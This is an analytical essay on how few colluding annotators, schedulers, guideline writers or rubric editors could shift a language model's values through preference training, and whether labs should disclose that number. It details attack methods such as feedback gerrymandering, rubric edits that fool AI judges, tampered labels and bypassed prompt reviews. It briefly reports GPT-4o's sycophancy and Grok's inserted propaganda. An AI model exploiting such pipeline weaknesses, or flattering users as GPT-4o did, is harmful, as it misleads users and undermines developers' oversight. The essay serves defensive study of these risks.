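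According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix suggests a lower figure. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The main text's figure may be the sum of these two, which is 18.7%. Either way, the filter removed half of the annotators, so the result doesn't show that a few people determined the verdicts. Removing a random half would probably have changed some close verdicts too.

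The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so a filter meant to improve quality would also have made the labels stricter. The way Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency may explain part of this. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes mild, borderline and severe prompts. An annotator who distinguishes between mild and severe prompts about self-harm will have a high ratio and appear inconsistent, while one who rates all of them as very harmful will appear consistent.

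Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered labels, so their study does not measure how much filtering would change a finished model. They say it is unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Tracing a model's behaviour to someone's labels may not reveal what that person thinks, because the same person can rate similar content differently. One annotator in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *PluriHarms*, when two prompts made essentially the same request in different words, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. A company that assumed an influential label was deliberate would sometimes accuse a person who might have answered differently on another day.

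### Records and privacy

To trace a model's behaviour to individual annotators, a company needs an identifier that stays with each annotator across projects and accounts. It also needs a log of which comparisons it assigned to whom. Otherwise it can't tell whether an annotator was influential because of their choices or because they received the most divisive questions. To check a coalition's influence by retraining, the company would also have to keep the training settings, the original answers and any labels that quality control discarded.

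Outside researchers rarely have all of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps, but do not reliably identify annotators and often lack detailed assignment logs. They are interested in these records because they suspect that stressful working conditions change how annotators judge, though they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a difficult month at one contractor could push many people's labels in the same direction and look like collusion. Timestamps and assignment logs would help to distinguish the two.

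Some open datasets identify each annotator by a code, including PRISM, *PluriHarms*, MultiPref and Community Alignment. Ghafouri and colleagues used the codes in PRISM and *PluriHarms* to compare each person's ratings. Anthropic's widely used comparisons from 2022 contain only the chosen and rejected conversations. Researchers could already try the whole procedure on MultiPref by scoring its annotators, relabelling the work of the most influential ones and retraining a small model. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

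Replacing names with codes does not make annotators anonymous. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* mentions data in which two annotators described themselves as Middle Eastern and only one as non-binary. Anyone who knew that the non-binary annotator had taken part could pick out all of that person's labels. Labels on questions about religion, family or politics could reveal beliefs the person had never shared with an employer.

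Annotators who write text can be identified even without a code. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), a model learned to recognise who had written the questions in several datasets. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.8 for a person who had written 24% of one dataset, but below 0.5 for the busiest annotators of another, MNLI. Annotators who only choose between two answers leave much less to identify them by.

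Tracing requires a company to keep annotators' identifiers for as long as it might want to investigate the model. Some other uses let it delete them earlier. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues use identifiers to group each annotator's comparisons before training a reward model, and can discard them afterwards. A manager could also use the influence scores used for tracing to dismiss annotators whose honest opinions had the most effect on the model.

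Training with strong differential privacy for each annotator would reduce the need for such records. No single person's labels could change the model's behaviour much, so the company would have little reason to trace a behaviour to one person.

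## Could fewer people do it without being annotators?

In a pool of 10,000 annotators with evenly assigned work, an estimated 300–1,700 would have to collude to shift a model's values by ten points on a divisive question. Needing that many colluders would offer little protection if one employee in another role could cause the same shift. Annotators only choose between answers, while other people decide who sees which answers, write the guidelines, pick the AI judges and set how much each kind of feedback counts in training.

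### Deciding who judges what

The person who assigns tasks can steer a model even if every annotator is honest, as Liu, Guo and Conitzer show in *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026). In their example, Alice tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob tends to judge political answers unsafe. If Alice gets a political answer and Bob gets a health answer, both answers will probably pass. If they swap tasks, both will probably fail. Either way, Alice and Bob do the same amount of work, and each answer gets one honest judgment.

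A scheduler could shift a model's values on family duty by choosing which annotators label that topic. Suppose 5% of comparisons concern family duty, and 60% of annotators always favour family while 40% always favour career. The annotators who favour career have time to label eight times as many comparisons as the topic needs. If the scheduler sent the topic only to them, every label would favour career, even though every annotator had answered honestly.

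Liu and colleagues tested the idea on existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. A program acted as the scheduler. It had each person's judgments of earlier items but not of the new ones. It predicted each new judgment from everyone's past judgments, then adjusted the prediction for how that person had differed from others on similar items. It then chose the assignment with the most predicted "unsafe" judgments, without changing each person's workload or the number and demographic mix of judges for each item. Reassigning people who were strict about everything gained nothing, because they would supply the same number of strict judgments anywhere, so the program relied on people whose strictness varied by subject.

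The first tests used DICES, a dataset of judgments about the safety of chatbot replies. Liu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter language model to predict these judgments, then compared it with models trained on six random assignments under the same limits.

| Design | People | Judgments per person | Change in replies flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval | Fewest colluders for the same labels |
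|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 | 32 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 | 25–28 |
| Larger dataset, few judgments | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 | 26–27 |
| Larger dataset, more judgments | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 | 28–32 |

The last column is an estimate based on another of their calculations. To produce the scheduler's training data under a random assignment in the first split, annotators would have had to flip 94 or 95 of the 312 labels, depending on the assignment. Each person had only three labels, so at least 32 people would have had to collude, whereas one scheduler needed no colluders. A smaller group might have caused a similar shift with different labels.

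The 63-point effect is an outlier. In the design with the most judgments, the effect's interval includes zero, and an earlier comparison with two other random assignments gave an effect of −5.5 points. Models trained on different random assignments in that design disagreed on 13% of replies, so chance mattered about as much as strategy.

The results were more consistent for driving videos, which 48 people had rated for danger. Each person's ratings of 18 videos went into training. When the program aimed for high ratings, the trained model's average score rose by 3.6 points out of 100, and the share of videos it rated as highly dangerous rose by 12.5 percentage points. When the program aimed for low ratings, the average score fell by 3.5 points and the share fell by 9.5 percentage points.

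To do this, the scheduler needs to know how each annotator tends to judge different items. When Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's past differences from the prediction across videos, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero. The records that would let a company trace influence to individual annotators would therefore also help a dishonest scheduler.

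One remedy is to set some assignments by a rule that ignores people's judgments and let the scheduler make the rest. Setting half of the video assignments this way cut the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points with one type of model and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another, without more ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set number of videos from each of four content groups helped less, and a similar rule for the chatbot replies had no clear benefit.

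These models only scored text and videos, so they resemble reward models more than chatbots. The effect could fade before it reached a finished language model, as the damage from some poisoning attacks does. But the method suits a manager at a labelling company particularly well, because annotators who receive an unusual mix of tasks have nothing to report, unlike annotators who are told how to vote.

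### Writing the guidelines and running the software

Guidelines affect every annotator at once. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of AI judges on images and text, revised its instructions so that annotators would look for omissions as well as errors and concentrate on major ones. All three annotators then agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. This shows that a few sentences can change how a whole pool judges, though it doesn't show that guidelines can push labels towards a particular value.

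Someone who wrote a guideline making it a major error to advise a person to leave an ailing parent would probably have more influence over the model's values about family duty than any realistic coalition of annotators. However, everyone who used the guideline would see it, and any of them could object.

The writers of a model specification have less direct control. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the flattery that GPT-4o showed after the April 2025 update. The rule did not prevent the flattery because other parts of training pushed the model toward it.

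Whoever runs the labelling software could bypass annotators by changing the labels they submit. Showing annotators their recorded choices would be a weak safeguard. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and explain their choices, but on 200 occasions the software presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't notice the swap 91% of the time, and many wrote a justification for the wrong answer.

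Software can also corrupt labels by accident. Wu recounts that people found a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, only by inspecting the data by hand months after its release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Choosing and instructing an AI judge

An AI judge also works from written instructions, usually called a rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how far someone could shift a judge's preferences by editing only the rubric, without noticeably lowering its performance on a standard benchmark. In the most extreme case, agreement with human labels on a set of safety comparisons fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is close to guessing. On the benchmark, agreement rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.6%.

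A reviewer might have approved the edited rubrics, since both people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons. Having three judges vote recovered at most 3.7 percentage points of the lost agreement. Testing the rubrics on a second benchmark recovered more than half of the largest loss on helpfulness, but none of the 27.9-point loss on safety.

The edits also affected models trained on the judge's choices. Another AI judge compared two versions of Llama 3 8B and preferred the one trained with the edited rubric only 40% of the time for helpfulness and 42% for harmlessness. These rubrics had lowered the first judge's agreement with people by 9.5 and 7.1 points. Ding and colleagues did not train a model with the rubric that caused the 27.9-point drop.

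An employee could also influence the labels by choosing a different judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten models as judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the rating scale. On factual questions, switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points. Leniency is the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so a change of that size would typically affect only about 2% of verdicts.

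Values may leave more room for influence than factual questions do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design choices mattered more on subjective tasks, such as rating how toxic a sentence was. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges differ in their preferences, with three of the four it analysed favouring longer answers and the fourth not. Judges that agree with people on average can still differ in such ways, so a company worried about family duty would have to test its judges on that subject.

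### Choosing what training rewards

Engineers decide which reward signals to use and how much weight to give each. OpenAI says these choices shape the model's final behaviour. After releasing the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, it said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

One narrow signal can have broad effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models started using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers containing these words in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. Some of the model's answers were then used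 as examples for further training, which reinforced the pattern.

This was an accidental change of style, and OpenAI doesn't report how many people worked on the reward. It is still good evidence that a small part of training can change a deployed model's behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 but didn't retire the personality until March 2026. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, showed the same pattern.

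### Editing the instructions a model receives

The clearest cases of one person changing a chatbot involve its system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before each conversation. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a single employee, who had changed the prompt without approval.

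A more serious case followed in May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's code review. xAI did not say in the statement who made the change or how many people were involved.

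Both changes altered Grok's instructions but not its parameters, so neither was a value shift by the definition used here. In the May case, the responses stopped within hours. But a user who asks about baseball and gets propaganda is unlikely to care whether it came from the prompt or from training, so a company should also count the people who can edit the prompt.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so the public could review changes, but publication is a limited check. In July 2025, Grok made antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a code update that was active for 16 hours and separate from the underlying model, according to NDTV. Willison noticed that some of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in its published prompt history, which the company updated by hand. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) listed xAI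 and Anthropic as publishing prompts, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not publishing them for their most advanced systems.

### When the model's own answers skew the comparisons

Honest annotators can reinforce an unwanted value without anyone interfering with their work. Their labels record which answer they judged better, but not why. If a model's sexist answers are also its most helpful ones, annotators who choose the helpful answers will also teach it sexism. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Tampering*.

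In their main experiment, they prepared a 7B model that wrote better answers when it used the word "AI" than when it didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and they paired the best and worst answers to each prompt as a preference comparison. Only the winning answer contained the word in 41% of comparisons, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. After training on the comparisons, the model used the word in every answer, up from 19%.

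When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when the difference in quality was only slight, but did not raise it when there was almost no difference. Hahm and colleagues prepared models to express sexism, populism, militarism and a tendency towards self-preservation in better-written answers, and the same selection process amplified these too.

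The minimum number of colluding annotators doesn't cover this case, because every annotator can judge honestly. The people with influence are those who choose the examples that teach the model to write answers before the comparisons begin. Replacing the annotators wouldn't necessarily help. Four independent reward models that preferred answers without "AI" still amplified the model's use of the word, because they also rewarded quality.

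Some defences worked, but the answers improved less. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining slowed the word's spread by the fifth round, but also slowed the improvement in answers. Two specialised reward models limited the word to 59% and 67% of answers. Those answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a reward model that let the word spread.

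A company wouldn't need to use these comparisons for its whole dataset. When Hahm and colleagues mixed them into ordinary preference data, 5% was enough to produce a reward model that amplified the word about as much as the original did. But they deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### A count for every stage

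To compare these positions, a company could choose one value shift, such as a ten-point drop in family-first advice, and estimate how many people would have to cooperate to cause it at each stage. If n₁ is the number for annotators, n₂ the number for schedulers, and so on, then

whole-pipeline count = the smallest of n₁, n₂, …, n_k

The Nakamoto coefficient also takes the lowest count across a system's essential parts. Here, though, each count depends on the checks someone would have to get past. The table shows an invented company with 300 annotators. It assumes that one person could cause the shift at any of the other stages if nobody checked their work, which no study has shown for a deployed frontier model.

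| Stage | People needed without checks | Check | People needed if the check works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50 | none | 50 |
| Task assignment | 1 | one reviewer approves changes to a random rule | 2 |
| Guidelines and rubrics | 1 | one reviewer tests edits on questions about family | 2 |
| Choice of AI judge | 1 | two reviewers approve | 3 |
| Training data and rewards | 1 | two reviewers approve | 3 |

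The whole-pipeline count is one without checks and two with them. The company would report a count of two along with the checks it depends on, and give a separate count for the system prompt, since editing the prompt doesn't change trained values. Adding another thousand annotators wouldn't change the whole-pipeline count, but adding a second reviewer for both task assignment and guidelines would raise it to three.

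A reviewer adds to the number of colluders only if the change can't go ahead without their collusion. The blind comparisons of rubrics suggest that an honest reviewer might approve a harmful edit, and someone at xAI got around the review process. In either case, one person would be enough. A company could ask trusted employees to test its checks by trying to get a harmless but noticeable change through.

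The number of colluding annotators needed still matters when fewer people in another role could shift the model's values. Outsiders can probably become annotators, or buy annotator accounts, much more easily than they can get a job that lets them change a reward signal. Employees with that access are also fewer and easier to identify, and software can log their changes.

Looking at each stage separately can also miss groups that span several stages. In the MultiPref example, three annotators who judged only the disputed safety pairs could supply as many relevant labels as 38 who judged the usual mix. A scheduler who sent those pairs to three willing annotators would reduce the coalition from 38 people to four, including the scheduler. If the company's checks prevented the scheduler from causing the shift alone, a table like the one above would omit this coalition, so its lowest count is only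 an upper bound on the number of people needed.

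## Should laboratories report the number?

No law or industry code appears to require AI companies to report how many colluding annotators it would take to shift a model's values, or even how many annotators they have. A company that wanted to report the first number would have to decide how to measure it, how much detail to publish and who should check it.

### What companies disclose now

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training content of each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) makes clear that this includes data for alignment and other late stages of training, so preference comparisons count. A company reports them in a section for miscellaneous sources, where it ticks a box to say that it used such data and describes the data in its own words. It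 doesn't have to state how many people supplied the labels, which vendors hired them, or what share of the training data came from their work.

The rules are stricter about AI feedback. A company that trains a model on another model's judgments has to name the other model if it is on the market. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data but does not name the vendors whose workers create data for it.

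The EU's voluntary code of practice goes slightly further. Companies that sign it agree to fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, which covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The recommended length is 300 words, which must also cover everything else about how the company obtained and selected its data. According to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the EU's AI Office can request this information if it gives a legal basis and a purpose, and must keep it confidential. The code also encourages companies to consider publishing the information. A company could already include its minimum coalition size in the form, but it isn't required to.

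California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish information about their training datasets, but it does not appear to require a count of annotators. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that the law demands detail on minor matters, such as when a company began using a dataset, but not on more important ones, such as how it filtered out dangerous material.

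Companies' own documents are no more specific. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that human reviewers judge answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. ConductAtlas, which compares technology companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's promise in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card to use only data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. It points out that Anthropic does not disclose those standards. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the GPT-5 system card's full description of training data, which refers to annotators only as "human trainers and researchers".

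If a new rule let companies describe their annotators in their own words, they would probably write more sentences like these. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 measures for grading the EU summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, applies them to summaries from across the industry in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

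In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab accuses most companies of box-ticking and criticises vague statements, such as that a company collected "some data" up to a certain date. The lab's grades reflect its own interpretation of the law, but several small developers, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, received As, so it is possible to fill in the template well. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A required figure with a fixed definition would be easier to enforce than a required description.

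### What could reporting achieve?

Reporting the number would let outsiders compare companies. Suppose a school system is choosing between two chatbots, and both developers say they employ thousands of annotators. The school system would learn more if they reported that shifting the model's advice on family duty by ten percentage points would take 15 colluders for one chatbot and 400 for the other.

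Those figures would be comparable only if both companies had used a common test, with the same threshold, questions and assumptions about what colluders know, while keeping their own training settings. Both would also have to finish training before measuring the shift, because any training after the preference stage could weaken or strengthen it. Lambert describes preference training as one of three main methods for turning a raw model into an assistant, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

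Even a shared test could reward carelessness. Experiments give only an upper bound, so a company that searches badly will report a larger number and look safer. Suppose two companies have identical annotators and training methods. One tests only random groups and finds that 50 people are enough. The other looks for the most influential annotators and finds that 14 are enough. The second company would get worse publicity because it searched better. To prevent this, the test would have to specify how to search, or someone outside the company would have to run the search.

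The test would also be expensive. If a company tested seven coalitions on one topic, and trained five models for each coalition and five on the original labels to average out chance differences, it would need 40 training runs. Ten topics would take 355 runs if tested separately. The company could reduce this to 40 by relabelling comparisons on all ten topics in the same run, as long as changes on one topic had little effect on the others. Each run would repeat only the later stages of training, which are usually much cheaper than training from scratch. Using a smaller model would cut the cost further but might give the wrong answer, since Fu and colleagues found that a model's size was a poor guide to how easily poisoning affects it.

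A company that had to publish the number would have a reason to divide sensitive topics among more annotators. In the MultiPref example, giving every annotator the same mix of comparisons raised the required coalition from three people to 38 without any extra labels.

A company might instead try to improve its figures by hiring many people who each do very little work, but this would inflate its headcount much more than its minimum coalition size. Suppose 300 annotators supply 12,000 labels on family duty, and 14 of the busiest could shift the model's advice by ten points. If the company hires 1,000 more people and gives each one comparison on the topic, its headcount more than quadruples, but the minimum coalition grows only from 14 to about 15.

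Some other ways of raising the number would be harmful. A company could discard the labels of honest dissenters, which would leave fewer people able to move the model in any direction. It could also replace all its annotators with an AI judge and truthfully report that no coalition of annotators could shift its model, even though the engineer who chose the judge might be able to shift it alone. A company should therefore report the whole-pipeline count as well.

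If one contractor's staff supply most of the labels on a topic, a manager there might be able to instruct enough people to shift the model. Several companies could depend on the same contractor. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the European privacy group noyb, lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among the customers of Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform. More than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, where their tasks include writing prompts and ranking answers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that Meta owns 49% of Scale AI.

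The companies on the customer list may buy different services, so the list does not show that the same people compare answers for rival models. If they did, one coalition could influence several models at once, and no single company's report would reveal it. A regulator would have to compare several companies' vendor lists.

Publishing which teams handle which questions could help an attacker choose a target. An attacker would learn almost nothing about whom to recruit from the number 14, but would benefit from knowing that a team of 300 at a particular vendor handles every question about family duty. A company could publish each vendor's share without naming the vendor, and fix a serious weakness before reporting it. Keeping everything secret would offer only limited protection, because annotators and their managers already know who does what.

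To count people instead of accounts, a company has to verify who its annotators are. Scale AI's way of doing this is already in dispute. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against the company in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, alleging that its platform Outlier collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers through invasive biometric checks. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the recordings into a video of a whole work session.

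Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). No regulator has established wrongdoing.

Counting annotators requires identity checks but not keystroke records. A single check at sign-up would not stop people from renting out their accounts later. Repeated checks would catch more of these rentals, but the complaints also cover repeated checks. A company could accept a less accurate count and state how it had verified identities. It should also avoid publishing figures for very small groups. If only four people label comparisons in a certain language, a published breakdown of their work could identify them to colleagues.

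### Is a higher number always better?

Whether laboratories should report the number depends on what the annotators are there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of the methods described in well-known papers, distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about something, such as whether an answer is accurate or what a community finds offensive. Or they can have some authority to decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public.

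If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgment, their independent influence is a fault, so a higher minimum coalition size is always better. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers can overrule any label they disagree with and remove annotators who keep departing from the guidelines, whether they are colluding or sincere.

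A high number would show only that annotators could not easily take control of the model's values from its designers. It would not make those values more representative of the public, because the designers would still be choosing them.

Coyne thinks Anthropic's early work better fits the role of providing evidence, because the company relied on its workers' own views of what was helpful or harmless. But he notes that the company also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which made their judgments less independent.

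Independence matters here because of the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each person has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. People who copy each other, or who ask the same chatbot, add much less. A standard formula for averages gives the number of independent people whose judgments would be as informative as those of a pool of n annotators:

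effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the average correlation between two annotators' errors (ρ) is only 0.05, then 300 annotators are worth about 19 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about 20. Enlarging the pool could make deliberate collusion much harder while adding hardly any evidence. A company that treats annotators as a source of evidence should therefore report how strongly their errors are correlated, as well as how many of them would have to collude.

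A low number is sometimes acceptable for this role. If three midwives correct a model's advice about childbirth and 300 other annotators have no relevant training, it is good that three people can change the model. The company would need other protection against a corrupt midwife, such as checking the labels against published medical guidance.

Annotators who have authority over a model's values should be able to change them. If even the whole pool could not do so, as may happen when annotators see only similar answers, they would have no authority in practice. When annotators do have authority, the question is whether different groups have a fair share of influence.

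Suppose two religious communities each make up 5% of the public, but one supplies 10% of a company's annotators and the other supplies 1%. In a pool of 300, the first has 30 people and the second has three. If 20 like-minded annotators could shift the model's advice on family duty, the first community might do so just by voting honestly, while the second would have too few annotators. A single minimum coalition size would not show this difference between the communities.

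The number also depends on the direction of the shift. In the earlier team of 300, with honest opinion split 60 to 40, 50 randomly recruited colluders could lower family-first advice from 60% to 50%. Raising it to 70% would take 75, because a smaller share of the recruits would have career-first labels to change. Under the formal definition, the number is the smaller of the two, so a company interested in fairness should report both.

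Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers accept their decisions. Companies or contractors select most annotators today for their skills or availability, so few pools are likely to qualify. Giving annotators authority can also give new power to whoever chooses among them. In "jury learning", one of Coyne's examples, a developer chooses which groups of annotators should determine a model's verdicts, and in what proportions, and could therefore have more influence than any annotator.

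### Which role suits questions of value?

Coyne thinks the evidence role is unsuitable for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. That leaves the other two roles. He favours the designers' own judgment on matters of style, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. He favours authority on political controversies because they affect the public more widely. Family duty could belong in either group, since it is private for most people but becomes political when it affects pensions, childcare or women's work.

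A company can't coherently combine these two roles for the same question. If it chooses annotators because they represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its designers, it undermines its reason for choosing them. Unclear instructions can cause similar confusion. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. They would also make a coalition test hard to interpret, because nobody could say what honest labelling was supposed to achieve.

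Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to defer to annotators while its designers keep most of the control. A company could do this by announcing that it would take 1,600 annotators to change its model's values and letting people infer that the public had chosen those values, when a few employees had written the guidelines that all 1,600 followed. To guard against this, a company should state which role its annotators have whenever it reports the number.

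Coyne recommends separate training data and methods for different qualities, so a company that followed his advice would need a separate number for each quality. It might accept that a small coalition could change how cheerful the model sounds, but not whom the model recommends voting for. Some developers have experimented with letting a representative group of people write the principles that an AI judge applies. A company that did this could estimate how many members of the group would have to collude to change a principle.

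### Four ways to report

| Form of disclosure | What it would show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One public number | a figure anyone can compare | hides its assumptions and rewards a weak search |
| A range from a fixed test | how many people were enough, and how certain that is | needs an agreed method and many training runs |
| Concentration figures | how a topic's labels are divided among people and vendors | doesn't measure the effect on the model |
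| A confidential report to assessors | the full method and records, but only to assessors | the public has to trust the assessors |

A single public number is the least useful of these, because a figure without its conditions would invite false comparisons.

Laboratories could most easily start by reporting concentration figures. A company could calculate the share of labels from its ten busiest annotators, or from its largest vendor, using records it should already have and without training a model. It should do this separately for each sensitive topic, because a small team can label one topic even when the overall pool is large. The figures would identify topics where the more demanding test is worth running, though they would not show how many people could shift the model. Companies could publish them in the optional comments box that the European Commission's template already includes.

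Companies could then give outside assessors the range and the records behind it. Assessors could choose the topics without warning the company, search for influential coalitions themselves, and look at coded annotator records that would be unsafe to publish.

Some assessors already have suitable access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

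Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to this, because Anthropic can't veto the report and so couldn't suppress an embarrassingly low number. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they could test coalitions of annotators only if OpenAI agreed to it. METR works with both companies and might be able to apply the same test to both, if their confidentiality terms allowed it.

Outside auditors could also help check the number. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors may be less able than METR to retrain a model, but they could make the whole-pipeline count more reliable by checking whether annotator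 counts are accurate and whether anyone really reviews changes to guidelines or task assignments. The commitments are voluntary, and because the companies hire the auditors, the standards would need to stop the companies from replacing an auditor who reported bad news.

### A sample report

The following one-page report is for an imaginary model, and every figure in it is invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
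|---|---|
| Model | Example-1 |
| Test questions | 100 questions about family duty, each asked 50 times |
| Value shift | a ten-point change in family-first advice, from a starting level of 60% |
| Role of annotators | to apply the company's guidelines |
| Labels on this topic | 12,000, out of 600,000 in total |
| People who supplied them | 300, from three vendors |
| Share from the busiest ten people | 11% |
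| Fewest people with more than half the labels | 90 |
| Share from the largest vendor | 70% |
| Well-chosen colluders needed to lower the figure to 50% | 11–16 |
| Well-chosen colluders needed to raise it to 70% | 16–22 |
| Random colluders needed to lower it to 50% | about 50 |
| Method | relabel the coalition's comparisons on this topic, repeat all later training, average five runs |
| Margin of error | about one percentage point |
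| Identity checks | identity document at sign-up; 2% of accounts suspended for sharing |
| Whole-pipeline count | 2, if a reviewer must approve changes to guidelines and task assignment |
| Who ran the test | an outside assessor, who also chose the topic |

The range of 11–16 comes from three tests. Relabelling the work of ten well-chosen annotators lowered family-first advice by 8.0 points, relabelling 14 lowered it by 10.3, and relabelling 16 lowered it by 11.4. The margin of error is about one point, so ten annotators clearly fell short of the threshold and 16 clearly passed it, but the result for 14 is uncertain. The true minimum could still be below 11.

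Randomly chosen colluders are less effective because they supply fewer labels and choose the family-first answer less often. The assessor's 14 people supplied an average of 110 labels each and chose family in 80% of them, so they had 1,232 labels to flip. Fifty random annotators supplied 40 labels each and chose family in 60%, so they had 1,200. An attacker with access to the company's records could aim for 14 colluders, while one who recruited strangers would need closer to 50.

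In this example, the most urgent problem is that one vendor supplies 70% of the labels on the topic. That is several times as many as the shift requires, so one dishonest manager there might be enough to cause it. The company could reduce the risk by dividing the work more evenly among its three vendors, without adding annotators or labels.

The report would be more useful if the company repeated it for each major model. Suppose next year's range is 5–8 instead of 11–16. If the busiest ten people's share of the work has risen from 11% to 25%, the company has probably let too few people do too much of it. If the shares have barely changed, the cause is more likely a change in training, such as a lower β, and hiring more annotators might not fix it.
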